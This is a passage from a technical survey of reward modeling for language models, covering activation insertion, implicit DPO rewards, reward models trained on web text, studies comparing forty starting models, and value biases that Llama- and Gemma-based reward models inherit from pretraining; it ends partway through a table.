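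The improvement carries over to other judges. On HelpSteer2, calibration rose from 0.585 to 0.670 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and from 0.651 to 0.709 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B-Base, whose score rose from 0.501 to 0.749 with the original judge. Llama started well below Qwen and finished slightly above it, which would be surprising if training only uncovered an ability that the starting score had measured. Each result comes from a single training run.

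### Inserting activations from labeled examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a conversion that leaves all the weights unchanged. It acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers put each labeled example into a template that ends with a question, such as whether the response meets a criterion. They record the output of every attention head at the last token and average it over the examples.
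2. A search procedure tries out different subsets of heads over 600 steps and favors those for which inserting the averages gives more correct verdicts on labeled examples.
3. For a new answer, the model runs as usual except that the averages replace the outputs of the selected heads. The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes".

The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on the original RewardBench.

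| Method | Safety | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdict | 75.9 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Prompted verdict with 8 examples | 80.0 | 87.7 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Probability of "Yes", nothing inserted | 50.0 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| LoRA training on 130 examples | 77.5 | 92.4 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Inserted activations, 12 examples | 74.3 | 93.9 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
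| Inserted activations, 130 examples | 78.0 | 94.7 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

The gain depends heavily on the baseline. The method scores 27 points higher than the same readout with nothing inserted, 5.3 higher than a prompted verdict, and 2.7 higher than a prompt with eight examples, though that prompt did better in Safety and Chat Hard. Twelve examples are enough to get about three quarters of the gain over the prompted verdict. On a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the method raised the overall score from 57.9 to 68.8.

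This is good evidence for elicitation because the inserted averages are the same for every new answer. They contain no information about the answer being judged, so the model must distinguish good answers from bad ones through its own processing. The averages can only influence which of the model's features affect the verdict.

Those features may not be the intended ones. The reported percentages fit test sets with 130 fewer pairs per category than RewardBench has, so the examples apparently came from the benchmark. They could have conveyed the benchmark's peculiarities as well as its standard of quality. The largest gain was in Reasoning, where style can reveal the right answer to math problems.

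A similar doubt applies to PreferenceHack, a benchmark that the same paper introduces. In one part of the benchmark, the wrong answer is always a lengthened one. The prompted Qwen model chose correctly in 1.4% of these pairs, and inserting activations from 80 examples raised this to 78.4%. A model could achieve that by starting to prefer shorter answers, without getting better at recognizing errors.

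### The implicit reward

A reward can also come from the difference between two models' probabilities. Let π₁ be a model before preference training. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes the average, over its own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

The best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

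π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this back into the average gives β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₂. The divergence measures how much the two policies differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so π₂ is the best policy. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term, β·log(π₂/π₁), is the implicit reward.

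Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of answer A from −50 to −45 and lowers that of answer B from −30 to −32. The implicit reward is β times the change, so A gets 0.5 and B gets −0.2. A scores higher even though the trained model is still far more likely to write B. DPO trains π₂ by using this implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a scoring head's output. The formula also works for existing pairs of checkpoints, so researchers can compare the preferences of Llama and Gemma models without training anything.

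Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive a reward from a single model with no preference training. They treat the model's raw outputs for each token as estimates of future reward. The resulting rewards for a complete answer add up to a constant times the answer's log-probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Ranking answers to the same prompt by this total therefore means ranking them by how likely the model is to write them. They report that the method outperforms prompted judges and can surpass trained reward models.

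Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the training text comes from an expert who writes nearly optimally according to the true reward, which is doubtful for web text. It also allows the predicted preference probability to be off by up to αHε/2, where α is the constant in the reward, H is the answer's length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.002, because a probability can't be off by more than 1.

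The formula also covers judges that score an answer by the model's log-probability of replying "Yes" to a question about it. These judges can give a bad answer a low score even when the model would have been likely to write it.

### When the implicit reward judges worse

An implicit reward and a scoring head can be compared cleanly because they can use the same starting model, preference pairs and loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the two fit their training data about equally well. On five kinds of data unlike the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

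In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both types from six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Some runs used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and others used RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. The table shows average pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
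|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head did better when familiar content was reworded, while the implicit reward did better when models trained on general chat had to judge math and code. Razin and colleagues explain only the scoring head's advantage, which they attribute to the implicit reward's dependence on the specific tokens in an answer.

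The mechanism is easiest to see with the network frozen beneath its output layer. One training step on a pair then changes the scoring head's score for a new answer in proportion to

h_new · (h_better − h_worse)

where each h is the hidden state at the end of an answer. If the new answer means much the same as the better one, their hidden states are probably similar and its score rises, whatever words it uses. The implicit reward instead changes the probabilities of individual tokens, and tokens compete for probability. Making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Certainly" less likely, even though both express agreement.

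In a small experiment, researchers wrote four answers agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, then trained models to prefer agreement. Scoring heads and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring heads still ranked perfectly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Razin and colleagues also tested a competing explanation, that an implicit reward judges poorly because the same model must learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognizing them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified them with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the scoring head, but the model couldn't produce a single correct cycle. This is possible because the implicit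 reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to that before, so a correct answer can become many times more likely and still be extremely unlikely.

### Reward models from web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, replaced preference labels with the order of ordinary text. They joined mathematical web pages into one stream and cut it into sequences of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each sequence serve as the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 serve as the better answer. The worse answers are the continuations of the other sequences in the same batch. A batch of 32 sequences therefore gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, and the full budget of 11 million tokens gives roughly 220,000.

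A scoring head learns from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. A penalty on the squared scores keeps them close to zero and limits the gaps between them. The worse continuations often come from the same web page or a similar one, so recognizing the topic isn't enough to identify the right continuation. When the researchers allowed cuts only between sentences, the passages in each batch were less closely related, and the average gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8.

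That gain of 7.7 points is for Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained model. The gains by domain were 16.1 points in Math, 5.4 in Safety and 7.4 on the remaining domains. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are peak values during training. More importantly, the baseline is the same model with a random, untrained scoring head. Such heads averaged about 26% across five random seeds, roughly what guessing would give, so the gain measures improvement over chance. The starting model, if prompted to judge, might have scored higher than the untrained head.

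| Starting model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pretrained | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pretrained | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 73.8 | 57.0 |

The starting model matters more than the web text. At 3 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Qwen model finished 10 points above the pretrained Llama model, and Fan and colleagues note that the instruction-tuned models already scored higher before training. Preference labels also matter a great deal. Skywork's Llama-3.2 reward model of the same size, which was trained on curated preference pairs, scores 74.7 on RewardBench 2. Training on web text closed only about a sixth of the gap between Llama-3.2-3B's untrained score and 74.7.

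The researchers also used the reward model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH problems, which raised its accuracy from 26.8% to 42.0%. With an untrained scoring head as the reward, accuracy still rose to 39.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on anything the reward model had learned from web text.

### Elicitation or acquisition

The strongest case for elicitation comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), which fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels the model generated itself. The method starts with eight randomly labeled examples and adds others one at a time, giving each the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the rest. A simple rule excludes contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A. The method keeps a change to the labels if it makes them easier to predict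 from one another, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that early mistakes don't become permanent.

They tested this on pairs of answers from the Alpaca dataset, using the majority vote of four people as the correct label. Llama 3 70B became a better judge after training on its own labels than after training on human labels with one annotator per pair. On tests of truthfulness and math, training on the model's own labels matched training on the correct ones. Prompting the same pretrained models without examples often did no better than chance, so results from prompting alone can greatly understate a model's ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgments. A reward model trained this way reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of one trained on human labels.

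Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a case where it should fail. They made pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. A person could teach the rule with a few labels. Elicitation can bring out a standard the model already associates with the task, but someone has to supply an arbitrary or personal one.

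Another test is how much information the labels contain. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 12 labels can single out one of at most 4,096 possible rules. That is enough to select a criterion the model already represents, but far too little to specify from scratch what makes code correct or a refusal appropriate. The 12-example result for inserted activations is therefore evidence for elicitation. This argument doesn't apply to Self-Evaluation Elicitation, whose judge supplied up to 96,000 grades. The model could have learned a good deal about GPT-5.4's grading habits from them, although the results with other judges suggest that some of the improvement isn't specific to GPT-5.4.

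Skywork's models far outperform those trained on web text, so good preference data adds something the web-text method doesn't supply. This is some evidence that preference training teaches new judging skills, but better labels may also be better at eliciting skills the model already had. Prompting with written criteria brought Qwen3-8B within about 3 points of Skywork's trained version on RewardBench 2, which suggests that much of the skill was there before that training.

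Two experiments could separate the explanations more clearly. One would repeat a conversion with the same number of labels but an invented standard, like the rule about the sun. If the model learned that standard just as quickly, success with few examples would no longer count as evidence of elicitation. The other would apply the same conversion to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. If elicitation is the right explanation, the converted model's accuracy should follow the progress of pretraining, and more labels should help little once the format and standard are clear. Wen and colleagues' results give a hint of this. Their method matched training on correct labels for a 70-billion-parameter model but fell moderately short for an 8-billion-parameter one.

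Training on mathematical web pages also raised the Safety score by 5.4 points. These pages contain few examples of when to refuse a dangerous request, so the gain probably reflects something the starting model already represented. Training a linear probe on the same text with the network frozen would test this directly, and an equal gain would favor elicitation.

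## Adding a scoring head to forty different language models

In the web-text experiments, the starting model mattered more than the training. Two larger studies also compared starting models, using the most common conversion, a scoring head trained on labeled answers. Ahrabian and colleagues converted 40 chat models with one recipe, and Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while varying the starting model, the data and the length of training. Both groups found large differences between starting models, but they disagree about which stage of training produces the best one.

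### The standard recipe

The conversion has six steps:

1. The developer replaces the language-modeling head with a randomly initialized scoring head.
2. A chat template turns each prompt and answer into one sequence. The template is a fixed format whose special tokens mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin and end. Each preference pair gives two sequences that differ only in the answer.
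3. The head scores each sequence at its last token. Code usually pads short sequences with filler tokens, so it has to find the last token before the padding, as *CRISP* specifies. Very long answers are another hazard. In *OR Else*, the code cut every sequence at 512 tokens, so the head scored only the beginning of a long answer.
4. The Bradley–Terry loss compares the two scores. If it stays near 0.69, its value for a tie, the model has learned little from the pairs.
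5. An optimizer updates the head and usually all the weights beneath it, at a learning rate that tends to fall with model size. *CRISP* used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 0.6 billion parameters and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for 4 billion, while *Nemotron-Cascade* used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 72 billion.
6. The developer picks a checkpoint, either the last one or the one that does best on held-out pairs.

### Predicting ratings instead of preferences

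A variant of the recipe trains the head on ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The head has five outputs instead of one, and training minimizes the squared error

L = Σₖ (wₖ · h + bₖ − aₖ)²

where h is the last hidden state, aₖ is the rating for attribute k, and wₖ and bₖ are that output's weights. This loss fixes the zero point that Bradley–Terry leaves open. A predicted helpfulness of 3 has the same meaning for every prompt, so a developer can filter a whole dataset with one cutoff.

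Ranking answers still requires a single number, so developers merge the attributes in a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues used

s = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

If one answer has predicted ratings of 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 on these attributes and another has 3.6, 2.8 and 3.9, their merged scores are 6.59 and 6.34. The first answer wins because it is rated more correct, although the second is rated more helpful. Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts, so a RewardBench score computed with them isn't an independent test. Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this problem by searching a grid of weights for each model, in steps of 0.05 and including negative values, and keeping the combination that ordered the most validation pairs correctly.

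The extra attributes may add little. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected direct comparisons of the same answers and used both kinds of labels to convert Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into reward models. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for regression on all five attributes and 91.5 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

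The results include an unconverted baseline, which most such studies lack. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0 as a prompted judge, so the conversions added 7.5 to 9.0 points. Some of that gain may come from replacing written verdicts with graded scores, because the baseline doesn't use verdict probabilities.

### Forty starting models on one dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues converted 40 chat models from ten publishers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into both Bradley–Terry and regression reward models. They used the same data and training schedule across models but searched ten learning rates for each one. The Bradley–Terry versions trained for one epoch on 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, which is only 106 updates. The regression versions trained for two epochs on about 20,300 rated answers, or roughly 630 updates.

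Half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 started from Llama 3 models, so Ahrabian and colleagues treated Llama as the default. The table compares Llama with the best model in each size group.

| Parameters | Training | Llama default | Best model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Regression | 67.8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 | 16% |
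| Under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | 55.6 | Gemma-2-2B, 69.9 | 14.3 | 26% |
| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | 77.7 | Qwen2.5-3B, 80.8 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 56.9 | Qwen2.5-3B, 70.5 | 13.6 | 24% |
| Over 6 billion | Regression | 83.2 | Gemma-2-9B, 88.1 | 4.9 | 6% |
| Over 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 68.7 | Qwen2.5-7B, 76.1 | 7.4 | 11% |

The paper describes the improvements as relative gains of 3% to 14%, but its scores show that these are percentage-point gains. The relative gains range from 4% to 26%.

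A Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 model comes first in every row. The choice of starting model matters for more than accuracy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models take on values from the models they start from, and a policy may learn less from a reward model of a different lineage.

The regression models averaged 75.6 and the Bradley–Terry models 62.6. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 across the 40 models. Falcon3-10B ranked third with regression but tied for 33rd with Bradley–Terry, while Phi-3-small ranked 30th with regression and second with Bradley–Terry. A model that is a good starting point for one loss can therefore be a poor one for the other, even when people labeled the same answers for both.

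Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also write that the gap between the losses is much smaller for stronger models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but their scores don't clearly show this. The gap averages 13.0 points and is 10.4 for the Qwen model, 15.8 for the Gemma model and 28.2 for Falcon3-10B.

The small amount of preference training more likely caused the low scores. Malik and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B with the same loss on about 350,000 pairs, and the resulting reward model scored 85.9 on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues started from the same model but made only 106 updates, and their reward model scored 62.1. Their Bradley–Terry results may mostly reflect how quickly each model adapts to a new head.

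### Choosing a starting model from its benchmark scores

Converting 40 models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so a developer would like to predict a reward model's accuracy from published scores. Ahrabian and colleagues compared their reward models' accuracy with scores on 33 ordinary benchmarks of skills such as coding, math and reading. Scores on several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with accuracy. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. People wrote its items to fool language models.

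They then measured coverage, the share of the top k reward models whose starting models are also in the top k on an ordinary benchmark. Even the better benchmarks covered few of the very best reward models. A benchmark needed to cover only two of the top five, a coverage of 0.4, to stay in the comparison.

A high correlation can coexist with poor coverage because the correlation depends on all 40 models, and weak models are easy to tell from strong ones. The regression scores range from 53.9 to 88.1, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Predictions from a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 are typically off by 8 × √(1 − 0.8²), or about 5 points. The third- and tenth-best models are only 5 points apart, so the benchmark can't reliably order the good candidates, even though it can separate them from the bad ones.

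Ahrabian and colleagues combined benchmarks using a regression that drops weak predictors. It kept five: two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters. Average coverage of the top five to ten models was 18% higher than with the best single benchmark. They fitted the final formula to all 40 models and measured its coverage on the same models, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

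Adding estimates of each model's pretraining data to the formula cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%. The estimates came from the probabilities that the models assigned to a million documents, such as code, books and encyclopedia articles. Models from the same family often shared one set of estimates, so the improvement may reflect which families do well rather than which data helps.

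### Which training stage makes the best start

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B from each training stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three were trained from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. So were Meta's Instruct version and Hermes 3, which had supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Researchers can therefore compare stages while keeping the pretraining, architecture and size the same.

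| Starting model | RewardBench, regression | Change from pretrained | RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | RewardBench 2, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 72.9 | – | – | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | +10.3 points (14.1%) | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 | +8.2 points (11.2%) | – | – |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | +11.3 points (15.5%) | 62.1 | 68.2 |
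| Tulu 3, DPO | 81.6 | +8.7 points (11.9%) | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 80.2 | +7.3 points (10.0%) | 58.8 | 68.7 |

The two RewardBench columns are from Ahrabian and colleagues, and the last column is from Malik and colleagues, who trained on far more data. Both groups got better reward models from every further-trained checkpoint than from the pretrained one. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model built from its pretrained version scored 68.2 on RewardBench 2, and the one built from its Instruct version scored 73.3. In early trials with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also found the Instruct version to be a better starting point than the pretrained one.

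Ahrabian and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised the Safety score by 20.2 points and Chat Hard by 17.1, but Reasoning by only 6.7 and Chat by 1.4. They suggest that the fine-tuning data contained many examples of safe behavior and difficult conversations.

For both Llama and Qwen, about half of the Instruct advantage on RewardBench 2 comes from Ties, the questions with several right answers. Starting from the Instruct model instead of the pretrained one raised Llama's Ties score from 54.1 to 76.4 and Qwen's from 71.1 to 87.6. Llama's Math score barely changed, going from 61.2 to 61.7.

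The groups disagree about the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the regression score fell by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning fell the most, from 85.8 to 78.5, although the reinforcement learning included math problems. They note that only 31% of the category's pairs are about math, but the official scoring gives math half the weight, so the small share of math pairs explains less of the drop than it seems to. Malik and colleagues found no overall drop. Over the two stages, Safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4, while Factuality rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and Math from 57.9 to 61.7.

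Part of the disagreement may come from the benchmark. Malik and colleagues also ran some of their models on the original RewardBench. One that started from the reinforcement learning checkpoint scored 83.7, and one that started from the supervised checkpoint scored 85.9. On RewardBench 2, the first of these models scored higher, by less than a point. The training settings differed, so this isn't a clean test, but it is consistent with a decline that appears on only one of the benchmarks.

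### Data mixture and epochs

Malik and colleagues used two preference datasets. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best average score on RewardBench 2 for each combination they report.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
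| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Combining the datasets gave the best average for every model trained on more than one mixture. The Skywork data helped most with Focus and Safety, and the Tulu data with Factuality. For example, the supervised Tulu 3 8B scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality with the Skywork data, compared with 71.3 and 74.3 with the Tulu data.

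The data also affected which starting model scored higher. With either dataset alone, Qwen trailed Llama by about 6 points, but with both, it led by half a point. A developer who compared the two models on only one dataset would have concluded that Llama was clearly better.

Qwen's advantage in math also depended on the data. With the combined data, the Qwen reward model scored 71.6 in Math, compared with 61.7 for the Llama model of similar size and 69.9 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The gap was similar between the pretrained versions, 68.3 to 61.2, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from pretraining. But with the Tulu data alone, the best Qwen model scored 64.5 and the best Llama model 63.9. That Qwen model had trained for two epochs, and the Math score after one epoch was 70.5, so the second epoch apparently removed most of the lead while improving scores in other domains.

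Training for one epoch is the usual advice, because reward models overfit easily. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch sometimes helps and that a third rarely does:

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (supervised), Tulu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B (supervised), Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
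| Tulu 3 8B (supervised), Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B (supervised), Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the highest learning rate, every additional epoch made the model worse. *Nemotron-Cascade* tested longer schedules on a 72-billion-parameter model and got the best results from a single epoch. The right number of epochs therefore seems to depend on the model, the data and the learning rate.

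### How much the starting model explains

Comparisons within a lineage give the strongest evidence that the starting model causes the differences. Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version share their architecture, size and pretraining, and the Instruct version was the better starting point for both groups, even though they used different losses, datasets and benchmarks. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because Qwen, Gemma and Llama models differ in almost every way.

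Size explains some of the gaps between families but not all of them. The largest gain in the 40-model study was 14.3 points, for a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters over a Llama model with 1.2 billion. Qwen2.5-1.5B, closer in size to the Llama model, beat it by 11.0 points. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models also beat slightly larger Llama models with both loss functions.

The training data is a more serious limitation. The HelpSteer2 team filtered out prompts containing code because their annotators weren't programmers, but code makes up half of RewardBench's Reasoning score. The 40 models had to judge code mostly from what they had learned before this training, which would exaggerate the importance of the starting model. More data seems to reduce the differences between starting models. On RewardBench with the Bradley–Terry loss, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 6.6 points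 higher than the supervised Tulu 3 8B in Ahrabian and colleagues' study. With Malik and colleagues' combined data, the gap was 3.0 points (88.9 to 85.9).

The choice of data can also matter more than the choice of starting model. Wang, Dong and colleagues converted the pretrained Llama 3 70B using each of four datasets and got RewardBench scores from 66.1 to 88.8. The unconverted Instruct version scored 76.0 as a prompted judge, well above the lowest of these.

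Another possible confound is the chat template. A pretrained model may have seen the template's special tokens rarely or never, and the head often reads its input at the last of them. A reward model trained from a pretrained model could therefore do worse because the formatting is unfamiliar rather than because its judgment is weaker. Neither group describes how it formatted text for the pretrained models. However, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.9 in Chat, nearly as high as the Instruct version's 95.3, so the head was clearly receiving useful information. Training the pretrained model with a plain-text format would test whether the template accounts for part of its deficit in Chat Hard and Safety.

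Ahrabian and colleagues chose among as many as 50 Bradley–Terry checkpoints per model (five at each of ten learning rates) using a validation set of about 352 pairs. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on that many pairs is 2.4 points, so the choice was partly random. This randomness doesn't inflate the RewardBench scores, since the validation pairs are separate, but it means that readers should give little weight to small differences between starting models, such as the 1.0-point lead of the supervised Tulu 3 over Llama Instruct with regression.

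Malik and colleagues report each model's best-scoring run on the benchmark itself, which favors models with more runs. The supervised Tulu 3 8B received most of the early tuning but still finished 4.6 points behind Llama Instruct, so uneven tuning can't explain Llama's lead.

The benchmark's answers may also favor some model families. When Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, reward models ranked answers from their own starting model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. Three of the eight models that supplied RewardBench 2's math answers are Qwen models, two of them math specialists. If the correct answers came disproportionately from these three, part of Qwen's lead in Math could reflect familiarity with their style. Scoring the Math prompts separately by which model wrote the correct answer would test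 this.

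## Llama and Gemma trained on the same preferences: which values carry over

When a question has several acceptable answers, the way a reward model ranks them reflects priorities rather than accuracy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, presented at ICLR 2026, Brian Christian, Jessica Thompson and colleagues examined how much those priorities come from the starting model rather than the preference data. They compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, first using models released by other developers and then using models they trained themselves in identical ways.

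### Exhaustive token search

The method comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes about 128,000 forward passes for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. It ranks every possible one-token answer, rather than only the answers another model happened to generate.

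The same developer trained two of the reward models in that study on the same preference data, one built from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". The Llama model gave its highest, 3.36, to "freedom", with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25. The two scales have no common zero point, so Christian and colleagues compare ranks instead of scores. Both models also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect this comes from the preference data, where such words may appear disproportionately in rejected answers.

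The 2026 paper connects these rankings to values using psychology's "Big Two" concepts, agency and communion. Agency concerns a person's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion concerns relationships with others (love, family, friendship). Psychologists have compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each. The researchers use the median rank of each dictionary's words to measure the reward model's preference for that concept.

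### Ten public reward models

The survey covers ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built from Llama and four from Gemma. Each model ranked 263 words as answers to 54 prompts. Of these prompts, 27 ask for the best thing and 27 ask for the worst, with small changes in wording.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This rules out the explanation that Llama-based models give words like "freedom" high scores whatever the question. That explanation was plausible because Christian and colleagues had found in 2025 that reward models tend to score common words higher.

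The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.40–0.43. If both families' ranks were normally distributed with the same spread, a random rank from the family that favors a category would beat one from the other family about 61% of the time. The two families' ranks therefore overlap a great deal.

Both the Llama-based and Gemma-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for Llama. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

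A second dictionary covers five moral concepts. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that for each of these concepts, one family gives the words higher scores in any context.

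The survey can't isolate the effect of the starting model, because the ten reward models differ in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. In Christian and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same ten models, the starting model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. When the analysis also included position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the starting model's coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position. But the three large Gemma-based models also held the highest positions, so a regression on ten models can't separate the two factors well.

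### Tracing the difference to the starting models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the models they started from. The researchers took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely each was to be the next token after the prompt. They found the same pattern as in the reward models, including the reversal when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed it too, so the difference was there before instruction tuning.

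To find the largest differences without choosing words in advance, they used the implicit reward, treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained on some unknown reward. For one-token answers, that reward is proportional to log q − log p, where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The trouble is that most of the vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and their tiny probabilities can differ by huge factors. The researchers therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

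MWLR = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The name stands for mixture-weighted log-ratio. The invented numbers below show the effect of the weighting.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
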